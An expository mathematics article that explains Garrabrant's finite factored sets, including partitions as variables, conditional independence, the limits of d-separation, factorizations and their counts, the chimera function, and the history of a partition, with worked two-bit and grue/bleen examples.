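# Finite factored sets, history and conditional orthogonality

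## Variables as partitions, and the problem with causal graphs

A finite factored set is a finite set together with a way of writing it as a product, much as one can write the 64 squares of a chessboard as pairs of a row and a column. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in 2021 as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of nodes and arrows that statisticians use to show which variables influence which others. The components of the product, called factors, represent independent sources of variation. A variable's history is the set of factors its value depends on, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. The main theorem connects conditional orthogonality to conditional independence in probability theory.

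Garrabrant presented the theory in May 2021 at Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), a summit meant to bring applied category theory to AI safety concerns. On 18 May MIRI (2021) announced "a major new result" and invited readers to an online version of the talk on Sunday 23 May. The transcript of the Topos talk, Garrabrant (2021), *Finite Factored Sets*, went up the same Sunday. A series of forum posts followed over the summer, and on 1 July, before the series was finished, MIRI ranked the work among its own largest results to date. Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), published that September, contains the definitions and proofs. The aim is to work out from statistics alone which variables come before which.

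### Partitions

A partition of a set S divides S into nonempty, non-overlapping parts that together cover S. Partitions serve as variables in this theory. The parts are the possible values, and each element of S takes the value of the part that contains it. In his talk, Garrabrant also describes a partition as a question about a hidden element of S, with one part for each possible answer.

The set {00, 01, 10, 11} of two-bit strings is small enough to check everything by hand. Three questions about a string give three partitions:

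| Element | X: first bit | Y: second bit | V: are the bits equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The variables are the partitions X = {{00, 01}, {10, 11}}, Y = {{00, 10}, {01, 11}} and V = {{00, 11}, {01, 10}}. The parts of X are x₀, where the first bit is 0, and x₁, where it is 1. The parts of Y are y₀ and y₁, defined the same way for the second bit. The parts of V are v₀, where the bits are equal, and v₁, where they differ.

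A partition records only how a question sorts the elements. "Are the bits equal?" and "Do the bits differ?" have opposite answers for every string, but they sort the four strings into the same two groups, so both questions correspond to the same partition, V.

The two-bit set has 15 partitions. The indiscrete partition {{00, 01, 10, 11}} is a question with only one possible answer, so the answer gives no information. The discrete partition {{00}, {01}, {10}, {11}}, written D below, is the question of which string it is. X, Y and V are the only partitions that split the set into two equal halves.

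A partition U is finer than a partition W, and W is coarser than U, if any two elements that share a part of U also share a part of W. The value of U then determines the value of W, so "W is coarser than U" means the same as "W is a function of U". D is finer than every other partition of the set. {{00}, {01}, {10, 11}} is finer than X, since its value always determines the first bit and sometimes the second as well. Neither X nor Y is finer than the other, because 00 and 01 share a part of X but not of Y, while 00 and 10 share a part of Y but not of X.

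Garrabrant writes U ≥ W when U is finer than W, which reverses the more common convention. He does this because he thinks of a partition as an ability to tell elements apart, and a finer partition gives more of that ability. In his notation, D ≥ X, and X ≥ the indiscrete partition.

The common refinement of U and W, written U ∨ W, is the coarsest partition that is finer than both. Two elements share a part of U ∨ W exactly when they share a part of U and a part of W, so each part specifies both values. If W is the variable for whether both bits are 1, then X ∨ W = {{00, 01}, {10}, {11}}. The elements 00 and 01 share a part because the value of W is "no" whenever the first bit is 0. When the first bit is 1, the value of W determines the second bit, so 10 and 11 are in separate parts.

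For the three partitions in the table, X ∨ Y = D, because the two bits determine the string. X ∨ V = D as well, because the first bit and whether the bits are equal determine the second bit, and Y ∨ V = D for the same reason. Each partition is therefore a function of the other two. X and Y seem like the original variables, and V like something computed from them, because of how the elements are named. If we rename the strings so that the first symbol gives the value of V and the second gives the value of X, Y becomes the computed one.

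### Conditional independence

A probability distribution P on S gives each element a nonnegative weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a subset is the total weight of its elements. Two partitions X and Y are independent under P if P(x ∩ y) = P(x) · P(y) for every part x of X and every part y of Y, where x ∩ y is the set of elements in both.

Conditional independence makes the same demand inside each part z of a third partition Z. Textbooks usually state it as P(x | z) · P(y | z) = P(x ∩ y | z), where P(x | z) is P(x ∩ z) divided by P(z). Multiplying both sides by P(z)² clears the fractions:

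P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

X and Y are independent given Z if this equation holds for every x, y and z. If Z is the indiscrete partition, its only part is S, and since P(S) = 1, the equation reduces to ordinary independence.

The two forms agree when P(z) is above zero, but only the product form is defined when P(z) is zero. Suppose the second bit always copies the first, so that 00 and 11 each have probability 1/2. The part v₁, where the bits differ, then has probability zero, and P(x₀ | v₁) would be 0/0. In the product form both sides are 0, so the equation holds. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that restates the theory in terms of random variables, adopts this as a convention, so that any two events are independent given an event of probability zero. The main theorem covers all distributions under which the factors are independent,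 including some that give certain parts probability zero. The textbook form would need an exception for each of those distributions.

Conditioning can destroy independence. If each of the four strings has probability 1/4, as with two fair coins, X and Y are independent. The events x₀ ∩ v₀, y₀ ∩ v₀ and x₀ ∩ y₀ ∩ v₀ each contain only the string 00, so each has probability 1/4, while P(v₀) = 1/2. This gives P(x₀ ∩ v₀)P(y₀ ∩ v₀) = 1/16, but P(x₀ ∩ y₀ ∩ v₀)P(v₀) = 1/8. X and Y are therefore not independent given V, because once somebody knows that the bits are equal, either one determines the other.

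The product form also gives a short proof that if W is a function of U, then W is independent of every partition T given U, under every distribution. Because U is finer than W, each part u of U lies either wholly inside a given part w of W or wholly outside it. If u is inside w, then w ∩ u = u, and both sides of the equation equal P(u) · P(t ∩ u). If u is outside w, both sides are 0. Informally, somebody who knows U already knows W, so learning T tells them nothing more about W.

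### Causal graphs and d-separation

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A probability distribution fits the graph if the probability of every assignment of values to all the variables is the product, over all nodes, of the probability of the node's value given its parents' values.

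Three shapes determine which independences such a graph implies. In a chain, A → B → C, A influences C through B, so A and C are in general dependent but become independent given B. The same is true of a common cause, A ← B → C. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and sunburn, but among days of equal heat the two are independent. With a common effect, A → B ← C, A and C are independent but in general become dependent given B. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but if the car will not start, ruling out one makes the other more likely. The earlier example of two bits and whether they are equal also has this shape.

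The d-separation rule combines the three shapes. A set Z of nodes blocks a path between two nodes if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle node is in Z, or a common effect whose middle node is outside Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. By a classical theorem, this happens exactly when the two nodes are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.

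Judea Pearl's theory of inferred causation works backwards from a table of probabilities, finding which independences hold and then looking for the graphs that would produce them. Chains and common causes produce the same independences, so one cannot tell them apart this way, but a common effect produces a different pattern. This makes it possible to infer arrows, and with them a direction in time, from data that contain no experiment. In the talk, Garrabrant calls the theory the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein.

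### Where the list of variables comes from

Pearl's method takes a collection of variables and a joint distribution over them. Garrabrant's criticism is that much of the result depends on the choice of variables, though people tend to emphasize the distribution. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, has divided the situation into the wrong variables, and any inference from those variables inherits the mistake.

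In the two-bit set, the causal direction we infer can depend on which variables we are given, even when the probability distribution stays the same. Suppose 00 has weight 9/16, 01 and 11 have weight 3/16 each, and 10 has weight 1/16. If we are given only X and Y, we find that they are dependent, since P(x₀ ∩ y₀) = 9/16 while P(x₀) · P(y₀) = 3/4 · 5/8 = 7.5/16. Two dependent variables fit X → Y and Y → X equally well, so we can't determine the direction. If we are also given V, we find that X and V are independent (3/4 · 3/4 = 9/16) and that Y depends on each of them. Provided that no variable is missing and no independence is a coincidence, the only graph that fits is X → Y ← V, so the first bit comes before the second.

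An obvious remedy is to drop the given list of variables, start from the set S and its distribution, and count every partition of S as a variable. Garrabrant proposes this, but ordinary d-separation then fails, even if the only partition added to X, Y and V is the discrete partition D.

D is a function of X and V, so Y is independent of D given {X, V}. X and V are also functions of D, so Y is independent of {X, V} given D. Suppose a graph on the four variables represents both facts as d-separations and has a path, free of common effects, from Y to one of the other three. If the first of the three that the path meets is D, the path up to D avoids X and V, so {X, V} does not block it. If the first is X or V, the path up to that variable avoids D, so D does not block it. Either way, one of the two d-separations fails. The graph therefore has no such path, so it d-separates Y from X when Z is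 empty, even though Y depends on X, as the weights above show.

We can still draw a graph that implies nothing false by putting an arrow between every pair of the four variables, all pointing the same way along some ordering. Such a graph implies no independences, so it doesn't help us infer the direction of time from them.

The problem also arises outside toy sets. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the general point with several numbers, their mean, and a third variable that is the mean plus independent noise. Their physical illustration is a gas whose temperature, a function of its particles' kinetic energies, is measured by a slightly noisy thermometer. The reading depends on both the temperature and the energies, but it is independent of the energies given the temperature, and independent of the temperature given the energies. No graph shows all of these relations. Garrabrant and colleagues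 report that D-separation, an older extension of d-separation to nodes that are functions of their parents, does not cover this case either.

Pearl's framework allows deterministic relations, but Garrabrant argues that its methods for inferring causal direction from statistics, as presented in the early chapters of Pearl's book *Causality*, lack the tools for variables that are largely functions of one another, unless one also has data from interventions. He claims that factored sets handle such variables better.

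In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Garrabrant was unsure whether determinism was central to his disagreement with Pearl or a distraction from it. He said the real disagreement might be over what he calls variable non-realism, the view that a variable is nothing beyond the information it carries. In a causal graph, if X and X′ are exact copies, one can still ask whether X or X′ causes Y. Garrabrant thinks the question makes no sense. It cannot arise for partitions, because two copies that sort the elements of S in the same way are the same partition.

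Garrabrant replaces Pearl's given list of variables with all the partitions of S, and the graph with a factored set. Where Pearl looks for a directed path from one node to another, Garrabrant checks whether one history contains the other. Where Pearl looks for two nodes without a common ancestor, he checks whether two histories are disjoint. This requires only the set S and a choice of which partitions are its factors, not a probability distribution.

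## Factorizations of a set

A set of partitions can serve as the factors of S if choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element of S. In the two-bit set, X and Y meet this condition because each combination of a first bit and a second bit gives exactly one string. X and V also meet it. If the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, the string must be 10, and the other three combinations give 00, 01 and 11.

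Garrabrant words the definition of a factorization to mirror that of a partition. The disjoint union of a collection of nonempty subsets of S is the set of all pairs (x, s) in which x is one of the subsets and s is an element of x, so an element that lies in two of the subsets appears in two pairs. The collection is a partition if the map that sends (x, s) to s is a bijection, meaning that each element of S appears in exactly one pair.

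A factorization of a set S is a set B of nontrivial partitions of S for which the map that sends each element of S to the parts that contain it is a bijection from S to the Cartesian product of the partitions in B. This product is the set of all ways to choose one part from each partition in B. A partition is trivial if it has exactly one part.

| | Partition of S | Factorization of S |
|---|---|---|
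| Its members | subsets of S | partitions of S |
| Condition on each member | nonempty | nontrivial |
| Way of combining them | disjoint union | Cartesian product |
| The bijection | from the disjoint union to S | from S to the Cartesian product |
| Sizes of the members | add up to the size of S | multiply to the size of S |

Partitions must have nonempty parts and factorizations must have nontrivial factors for the same reason. The empty set adds no pairs to a disjoint union, so we could otherwise add it to any partition. There is only one way to choose a part from the indiscrete partition, so we could otherwise add it to any factorization. By a similar convention, we leave out 1 when we list the ways to factor 6.

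The members of a factorization B are its factors, and the size of a factor is its number of parts. A factored set is a pair F = (S, B), and it is finite if S is finite. Garrabrant calls B the basis of F and the number of factors in B the dimension of F. The two-bit set with basis {X, Y} and the same set with basis {X, V} are different finite factored sets.

### What fails, and what is left

Hannan and Harding (2013), in *Automorphisms of decompositions*, give a test for finite sets that is quicker to apply than the definition. B is a factorization of S if the common refinement of its members is the discrete partition D and their numbers of parts multiply to the number of elements in S. The first condition means that no two elements lie in the same part of every member of B, so different elements correspond to different choices of one part from each member. Since there are also exactly as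 many choices as elements, every choice corresponds to one element.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. Let W again be the partition by whether both bits are 1, and let Q = {{00, 01}, {10}, {11}}.

| Candidate | Common refinement | Number of choices | A choice that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X} | X | 2 | x₀ contains both 00 and 01 |
| {X, W} | Q | 4 | x₀ and "not both 1" have 00 and 01 in common |
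| {X, Y, V} | D | 8 | x₀, y₀ and v₁ have no element in common |
| {X, Q} | Q | 6 | x₁ and {00, 01} have no element in common |

In the last row, the two partitions share the part {00, 01}, and sharing a part always prevents a factorization. If two factors share a part T, the first factor also has another part T′, because it is nontrivial. T′ and T do not overlap, so choosing T′ from the first factor and T from the second leaves no element in common.

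The choices together always cover S, because each element lies in one part of every partition, so covering S is also not enough for a factorization. For example, the partitions {{0, 1}, {2, 3, 4}} and {{0, 2, 4}, {1, 3}} of {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} give four choices, whose intersections are {0}, {1}, {2, 4} and {3}. All four are nonempty and together they cover the set, but 2 and 4 lie in the same part of both partitions.

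W cannot be a factor of the two-bit set, whatever we pair it with, because one of its parts has three elements and the other has one. Harding (2016) proves in *Wigner's theorem for an infinite set* that all parts of a factor have the same number of elements. For a finite set, if we fix one part of a factor b and choose one part from each of the other factors, each combination of choices gives exactly one element of the fixed part. The fixed part therefore has as many elements as there are combinations, and this number is the same for every part of b.

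Harding also proves the converse, that any partition into equal parts can belong to a factorization. For a finite set, write the elements in a grid with one row for each part. The columns then form a second partition, and a row and a column always meet in one cell. (If the rows have one element each, the partition is D and needs no partner.)

The nontrivial partitions of the two-bit set with equal parts are D, X, Y and V. D has size 4, so it must stand alone, while X, Y and V have size 2 and must come in pairs. That leaves four factorizations:

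- {D}
- {X, Y}
- {X, V}
- {Y, V}

Garrabrant defines a trivial factorization as one with at most one factor. Every set has exactly one trivial factorization. It is {D}, where the partition D puts each element in its own part, unless the set has only one element. In that case the trivial factorization has no factors, just as the number 1 is the product of no primes.

### Counting factorizations

The sizes of the factors multiply to n, the number of elements. If n is prime, the only factor is D, which has n parts, so the factorization is trivial. If n is a product of r primes, a factorization has at most r factors, because each factor has size at least 2.

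One way to count the factorizations with sizes k₁, k₂, and so on starts with a box of k₁ × k₂ × … cells. There are n! ways to put the n elements of S in the box, one per cell. Each filling gives a factorization. Two elements are in the same part of the first factor if they have the same first coordinate, and likewise for the other factors.

Many fillings give the same factorization. Permuting the k₁ positions along the first side of the box does not affect which elements share a part, and neither does permuting the positions along any other side. This accounts for k₁! · k₂! · … rearrangements. If m sides have the same length, we can also exchange them in m! ways, because a factorization is a set and its factors have no order. Since every side has at least two positions, each of these rearrangements, apart from the one that does nothing, moves some element to a new cell. Every factorization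 with these sizes therefore comes from the same number of fillings, and the number of factorizations is

n! / (k₁! · k₂! · … · m₁! · m₂! · …)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers of times that each different size occurs. Adding up the results for every way of writing n as a product gives the total.

| Elements | Factor sizes | Number of factorizations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4!/4! = 1 | |
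| 4 | 2 · 2 | 4!/(2! · 2! · 2!) = 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | |
| 6 | 2 · 3 | 6!/(2! · 3!) = 60 | 61 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | |
| 8 | 2 · 4 | 8!/(2! · 4!) = 840 | |
| 8 | 2 · 2 · 2 | 8!/(2! · 2! · 2! · 3!) = 840 | 1,681 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | |
| 12 | 2 · 6 | 12!/(2! · 6!) = 332,640 | |
| 12 | 3 · 4 | 12!/(3! · 4!) = 3,326,400 | |
| 12 | 2 · 2 · 3 | 12!/(2! · 2! · 3! · 2!) = 9,979,200 | 13,638,241 |

The totals agree with those in Garrabrant's paper. The 60 for six elements is also easy to confirm. There are 10 ways to split six elements into two groups of three, and 6 ways to pair the members of one group with the members of the other. The three pairs are the parts of the second factor.

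The number of factorizations of a set of n elements depends more on how n factors than on its size. A set of 22 elements has about 14 trillion factorizations, fewer than a set of 20, because 2 · 11 is the only way to write 22 as a product of smaller numbers. A set of 23 has one factorization, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹.

Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not have these totals, and on 30 April 2021 he added them as sequence A338681. *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021) describes the sequence as a multiplicative analogue of the Bell numbers, which count the partitions of a set. It also gives a recurrence by Andrew Howroyd that avoids listing the products that equal n. The total is n! · R(n, 0), where R(1, k) = 1/k! and, for n > 1, R(n, k) is the sum of R(n/d, k + 1)/d! over the divisors d > 1 of n. Each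 step picks the size d of one more factor, and k is the number of factors already chosen. For n = 4, choosing 4 at once contributes 1/24 and choosing 2 twice contributes 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8, so the total is 24 · (1/24 + 1/8) = 4.

The idea appeared earlier in work on the foundations of quantum mechanics. Hannan and Harding call a list of n partitions that passes their test a factor n-tuple. For a set of pᵏ elements, with p prime, they found (pᵏ)!/(k! · (p!)ᵏ) ways to split it into k factors of size p, which gives the 840 in the table for p = 2 and k = 3. For 27 elements, they counted 5,001,134,190,558,105,600,000 ways to split the set into a factor of size 3 and a factor of size 9.

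Harding's list for a four-element set has eight entries and Garrabrant's has four, because Harding works with ordered pairs of partitions and allows the indiscrete partition. In Harding's list, {X, Y} appears as both (X, Y) and (Y, X), and {D} appears as D paired with the indiscrete partition in either order. Harding also explains that a bijection from S to A₁ × A₂ writes S as a product, and that two such bijections give the same pair of partitions exactly when they differ only in the names of the elements of A₁ and A₂. A factorization is therefore a way of writing S as a product that ignores how the elements of the factors are named.

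### The chimera function

In a factored set, we can build an element to order by taking its value on each factor from an element of our choice. Write s ~_b t if s and t lie in the same part of b. Garrabrant's Theorem 1 makes this property equivalent to the definition:

A set B of nontrivial partitions of S is a factorization if and only if, for every function g from B to S, there is exactly one s in S with s ~_b g(b) for all b in B.

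The function g assigns an element g(b) to each factor b, and s must lie in the same part of b as g(b) for every b. To prove one direction of the theorem, suppose B is a factorization and g is any such function. Taking the part of each b that contains g(b) gives one part from each factor. By the definition of a factorization, exactly one element lies in all of these parts, and that element is s.

Conversely, suppose the condition on g holds, and choose one part from each b in B. Every part is nonempty, so we can pick an element g(b) from the part chosen for b. By the condition, exactly one s is in the same part of b as g(b) for every b in B. This s is the only element in all the chosen parts, so B is a factorization.

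The chimera function χ sends g to this unique element. Garrabrant named it that because it fuses properties of different elements into one. Most later proofs combine only two elements, s and t. If C is a subset of B, then χ_C(s, t) is the element that agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on the others.

Its value depends on the factorization as well as on s and t. With C = {X}, the first bit comes from s in both bases, {X, Y} and {X, V}. The second bit comes from t under {X, Y}, but under {X, V} t determines whether the bits are equal.

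| s | t | χ_{X}(s, t) under {X, Y} | χ_{X}(s, t) under {X, V} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
| 00 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
| 10 | 00 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| 00 | 01 | 01 | 01 |

In the first row, the result under {X, Y} takes its second bit from 11, which gives 01. Under {X, V}, the result's bits must be equal, as they are in 11, which gives 00. The two columns agree exactly when s and t have the same first bit, as in the last row, because t then already has the required value of X and the result is t under either basis.

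Several identities follow from the definition by checking the factors one at a time. Taking every factor from s gives χ_B(s, t) = s, and taking none gives χ_{}(s, t) = t. Exchanging the sources is the same as exchanging C for the remaining factors, so χ_C(t, s) = χ_{B∖C}(s, t), where B∖C is the set of factors not in C. Two further identities handle intersections and unions of sets of factors:

χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t)

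χ_{C∪D}(s, t) = χ_C(s, χ_D(s, t))

Here D stands for a second set of factors, not the discrete partition. In the identity for intersections, the factors outside C take their values from t. The factors in C take theirs from χ_D(s, t), which uses s on the factors in D and t on the rest. So only the factors in both sets take their values from s. In the identity for unions, the factors in C take their values from s and the others take theirs from χ_D(s, t), so every factor in at least one of the sets takes its value from s.

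The set of eight three-bit strings can be factored into B₁, B₂ and B₃, one factor for each bit. Let C = {B₁, B₂}, D = {B₂, B₃}, s = 000 and t = 111. Then χ_D(s, t) = 100. Applying χ_C to 100 and 111 keeps the first two bits of 100 and the last bit of 111, which gives 101. Only the second bit comes from 000, and B₂ is the only factor in both C and D.

For subsets T and R of S, χ_C(T, R) is the set of all χ_C(t, r) with t in T and r in R. In the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, χ_{X}(x₀, S) = x₀, since the first bit must be 0 and the second can be 0 or 1. But χ_{X}(v₀, S) = S, because v₀ contains strings starting with 0 and with 1, and the second bit can come from any string in S.

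### Grue and bleen

Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. Garrabrant calls the symbol bleen if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. The words come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used them in the 1950s in a puzzle about induction. His definitions used the time at which someone examines an object instead of a number.

This example is the two-bit set with different labels. Let the first bit be 0 for blue and 1 for green, and let the second bit be the number. Then X is the color, Y is the number, and V is whether the symbol is bleen or grue. Any two of these three form a factorization of the set.

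As with the renamed strings earlier, nothing in the set itself is a reason to prefer blue and green to grue and bleen, or the reverse. Grue and bleen can seem artificial because their definitions mention both color and number. But somebody who grew up with grue and bleen could define blue as "bleen and 0, or grue and 1", and could call blue artificial for the same reason.

A probability distribution can favor one factorization over another. Suppose a symbol is blue with probability 3/4 and, independently, 0 with probability 2/3. Blue 0 then has probability 1/2, blue 1 has 1/4, green 0 has 1/6 and green 1 has 1/12. The probability of bleen (blue 0 or green 1) is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12. If color and grue/bleen were independent, a symbol would be both blue and bleen with probability 3/4 · 7/12 = 7/16. But the only symbol that is both is blue 0, which has probability 1/2.

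Color and grue/bleen can also be the independent pair, with number depending on both. This happens under the unequal weights from the earlier example, where 00 (now blue 0) has probability 9/16. A machine could produce symbols with these frequencies by choosing the color at random, separately choosing grue or bleen at random, and printing the number that fits both.

Choosing a factorization means assuming that its factors are independent, because the distributions that go with a factored set are the ones under which they are. A distribution on four elements has three free probabilities, since the fourth makes the total 1. Two independent factors of size 2 have only two free probabilities, so a basis like {X, Y} excludes most distributions. The trivial factorization has only one factor, so it imposes no independence and excludes no distributions. As Garrabrant and colleagues note, every distribution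 therefore has a model with one factor.

A distribution does not always determine which factorization to choose. If all four symbols are equally likely, any two of color, number and grue/bleen are independent, so the distribution fits all four factorizations. In a part of his paper that he labels speculative, Garrabrant suggests that factored sets can show which concepts are more primitive. This would require less symmetric frequencies.

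In the restatement by Garrabrant and colleagues, the assumption comes earlier. Each element is defined as a list of coordinates, one for each factor, so writing down the elements already fixes the factorization. In the 2021 version, S is a bare set and the basis is chosen separately. If the basis is color and number, we need both factors to tell whether a symbol is bleen. If it is color and grue/bleen, we need both to tell whether the symbol is a 0.

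## The history of a partition, and orthogonality

Once we choose the factors of a set, every variable on the set is a function of them, because the values of all the factors together pick out a single element. Many variables depend on only some of the factors. If the factors of a chessboard are the row and the column, the row alone determines whether a square is in the top half, but the square's color depends on both. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.

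As before, X partitions the two-bit set by the first bit, Y by the second bit, V by whether the bits are equal, and W by whether both bits are 1, while D is the discrete partition. U, T and R are arbitrary partitions of S in a finite factored set (S, B).

### Generating a partition

Garrabrant defines generation with the chimera function. A set C of factors generates U if χ_C(u, S) = u for every part u of U. That is, if we take any element of u, keep its values on the factors in C, and replace its other values with those of any element of S, the result is still in u. In the two-bit set with basis {X, Y}, the set {X} generates X, because χ_{X}(x₀, S) = x₀ and χ_{X}(x₁, S) = x₁. It does not generate V, because χ_{X}(v₀, S) is all of S.

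C generates U exactly when U is coarser than ⋁C, the common refinement of the factors in C. In other words, the values of the factors in C determine the value of U.

To prove the equivalence, note that χ_C(u, S) always contains u, since χ_C(s, s) = s. The definition therefore only requires that χ_C(s, t) lies in the same part of U as s for all s and t in S. Suppose this holds, and let s and t agree on every factor in C. Then χ_C(s, t) = t, so t lies in the same part of U as s. Hence U is coarser than ⋁C. Conversely, suppose U is coarser than ⋁C. Since χ_C(s, t) agrees with s on every factor in C, the two lie in the same part of ⋁C, and therefore in the same part of U.

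The whole basis B generates every partition, because ⋁B = D. If C generates U, then so does every set of factors containing C, and C also generates every partition coarser than U. Any two elements agree on every factor in the empty set, so ⋁∅ is the indiscrete partition, which is the only partition the empty set generates.

### Why there is a smallest generating set

Suppose two sets of factors, C and C′, both generate U. Then their intersection generates U as well. The proof uses the chimera identity for intersections:

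χ_{C∩C′}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_{C′}(s, t), t)

Because C generates U, the right-hand side lies in the same part of U as χ_{C′}(s, t), which lies in the same part as s because C′ generates U. So χ_{C∩C′}(s, t) lies in the same part as s for every s and t, and C ∩ C′ generates U. In the three-bit set, for example, {B₁, B₂} and {B₂, B₃} both generate the partition by the second bit, and so does {B₂}.

B generates U and has finitely many subsets, so we can intersect all the subsets that generate U one after another. The result still generates U and is contained in every other generating set. We call it the history of U, written h(U). Adding factors to a generating set gives another generating set, so the subsets of B that generate U are exactly those that contain h(U).

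In his interview with Filan, Garrabrant stresses that the history is smallest by inclusion, not just by number of factors. Any set of factors that fixes U must include all of h(U), so two different minimal sets can't both fix U. If two non-overlapping sets of factors each fixed U, the empty set would fix it too, and U would have only one part.

This depends on the partitions being factors. Chris van Merwijk, commenting on the June 2021 installment of *Finite Factored Sets*, asked whether one could drop the factorization and say that any set of partitions generates U whenever U is coarser than their common refinement. He guessed that closure under intersection would survive, though he had not checked. Closure fails in the two-bit set, because {Y} and {X, V} both fix Y but have no member in common, and the empty set does not fix Y. The proof above breaks down because {X, Y, V} is not a factorization,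 so it has no chimera function. Garrabrant replied that he could adopt the simpler definition but didn't think it would be useful, and that it would not extend to partitions of a subset of S, which he needs for conditioning.

A history also includes factors that are needed for only some strings. If the first bit is 0, we know without looking at the second that the bits are not both 1. But neither bit alone determines W for every string, so h(W) contains both factors. Garrabrant makes the same point to Filan about checking whether a string is all zeros. Somebody who reads the bits in order can stop at the first 1, but the history still includes every bit, because one has to name the bits in advance.

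### Checking one factor at a time

To find a history by hand, we can test each factor separately:

A factor b is in h(U) exactly when some two elements that differ only in b lie in different parts of U.

A factor b is in h(U) exactly when some two elements that differ only in b lie in different parts of U. If b is not in h(U), the set of all the other factors contains h(U), so it generates U. Two elements that differ only in b agree on all the other factors, so they share a part of U. If b is in h(U), the set of all the other factors does not contain h(U), so it does not generate U. Some two elements therefore agree on all the other factors but lie in different parts of U, and since they are different elements, they must differ in b. Garrabrant uses both directions of this test in a later proof without stating it separately.

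The two-bit set with basis {X, Y} has only four pairs to check. The pairs {00, 10} and {01, 11} differ only in the first bit, and {00, 01} and {10, 11} differ only in the second. If the strings are the corners of a square, these pairs are its sides. The table gives the result for each of the fifteen partitions, with an example of a separated pair of each kind if one exists.

| Partition | Separated pair that differs only in the first bit | Separated pair that differs only in the second bit | History |
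|---|---|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | none | none | {} |
| X: {00, 01}, {10, 11} | 00, 10 | none | {X} |
| Y: {00, 10}, {01, 11} | none | 00, 01 | {Y} |
| V: {00, 11}, {01, 10} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {00}, {01, 10, 11} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {01}, {00, 10, 11} | 01, 11 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {10}, {00, 01, 11} | 00, 10 | 10, 11 | {X, Y} |
| W: {11}, {00, 01, 10} | 01, 11 | 10, 11 | {X, Y} |
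| {00, 01}, {10}, {11} | 00, 10 | 10, 11 | {X, Y} |
| {10, 11}, {00}, {01} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {00, 10}, {01}, {11} | 01, 11 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {01, 11}, {00}, {10} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {00, 11}, {01}, {10} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| {01, 10}, {00}, {11} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |
| D: {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | 00, 10 | 00, 01 | {X, Y} |

The indiscrete partition has an empty history, X and Y each have one factor in their history, and the other twelve partitions have both. We can confirm this count without the pairs. {X} generates only X and partitions coarser than X, and the only coarser one is the indiscrete partition. Similarly, {Y} generates only Y and the indiscrete partition, so the other twelve need both factors.

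If we change the basis to {X, V}, different pairs count as differing in one factor. The strings 00 and 11 now differ only in X, because the bits are equal in both, and so do 01 and 10. The strings 00 and 01 differ only in V, and so do 10 and 11. Y separates 00 from 11 and also 00 from 01, so its history now contains both factors. V doesn't separate either of the pairs that differ only in X, so its history is {V}. The other two factorizations of the set work the same way:

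| Partition | History under {X, Y} | History under {X, V} | History under {Y, V} | History under {D} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | {X} | {X} | {Y, V} | {D} |
| Y | {Y} | {X, V} | {Y} | {D} |
| V | {X, Y} | {V} | {V} | {D} |

One concept is more basic than another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. This gives an exact meaning to the claim that blue is more basic than grue, or the reverse. Under the trivial factorization {D}, every partition except the indiscrete one has the same history, so none of these partitions is more basic than another.

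Most partitions of a larger set have every factor in their history. In the three-bit set, {B₁, B₂} generates the partitions coarser than or equal to B₁ ∨ B₂, which has four parts. Merging these parts gives 15 partitions, counting the one that leaves them all separate, and 12 of the 15 have both factors in their history, as in the table above. Each of the three pairs of factors is therefore the history of 12 partitions, and each single factor is the history of one, as is the empty set. A set of eight elements has 4,140 partitions, so the remaining 4,100 have all three factors in their history.

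### The history of two variables together

The history of a common refinement is the union of the histories:

h(U ∨ T) = h(U) ∪ h(T)

The history of U ∨ T is h(U) ∪ h(T). Both U and T are coarser than U ∨ T, so any set of factors that generates U ∨ T also generates U and T. In particular, h(U ∨ T) generates both, so it contains h(U) ∪ h(T). Conversely, h(U) ∪ h(T) generates both U and T because it contains their histories. The common refinement of its factors is therefore finer than both U and T, and so finer than U ∨ T. Hence h(U) ∪ h(T) generates U ∨ T and must contain h(U ∨ T).

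The history of a factor b is {b}, since {b} generates b and the empty set does not. By the union rule, the history of ⋁C is C for any set C of factors, so every set of factors is the history of some partition. A basis with n factors therefore gives 2ⁿ different histories.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the history h(U) of a variable U is the union of the histories of its values, where the history of a value u is the history of the question "Is the element in u?" This follows from the union rule, because U is the common refinement of these yes-or-no questions. For the partition {00, 01}, {10}, {11} with basis {X, Y}, we can answer "Is the element in {00, 01}?" from the first bit alone, but we need both bits to answer "Is it 10?", so the history of the partition is {X, Y}.

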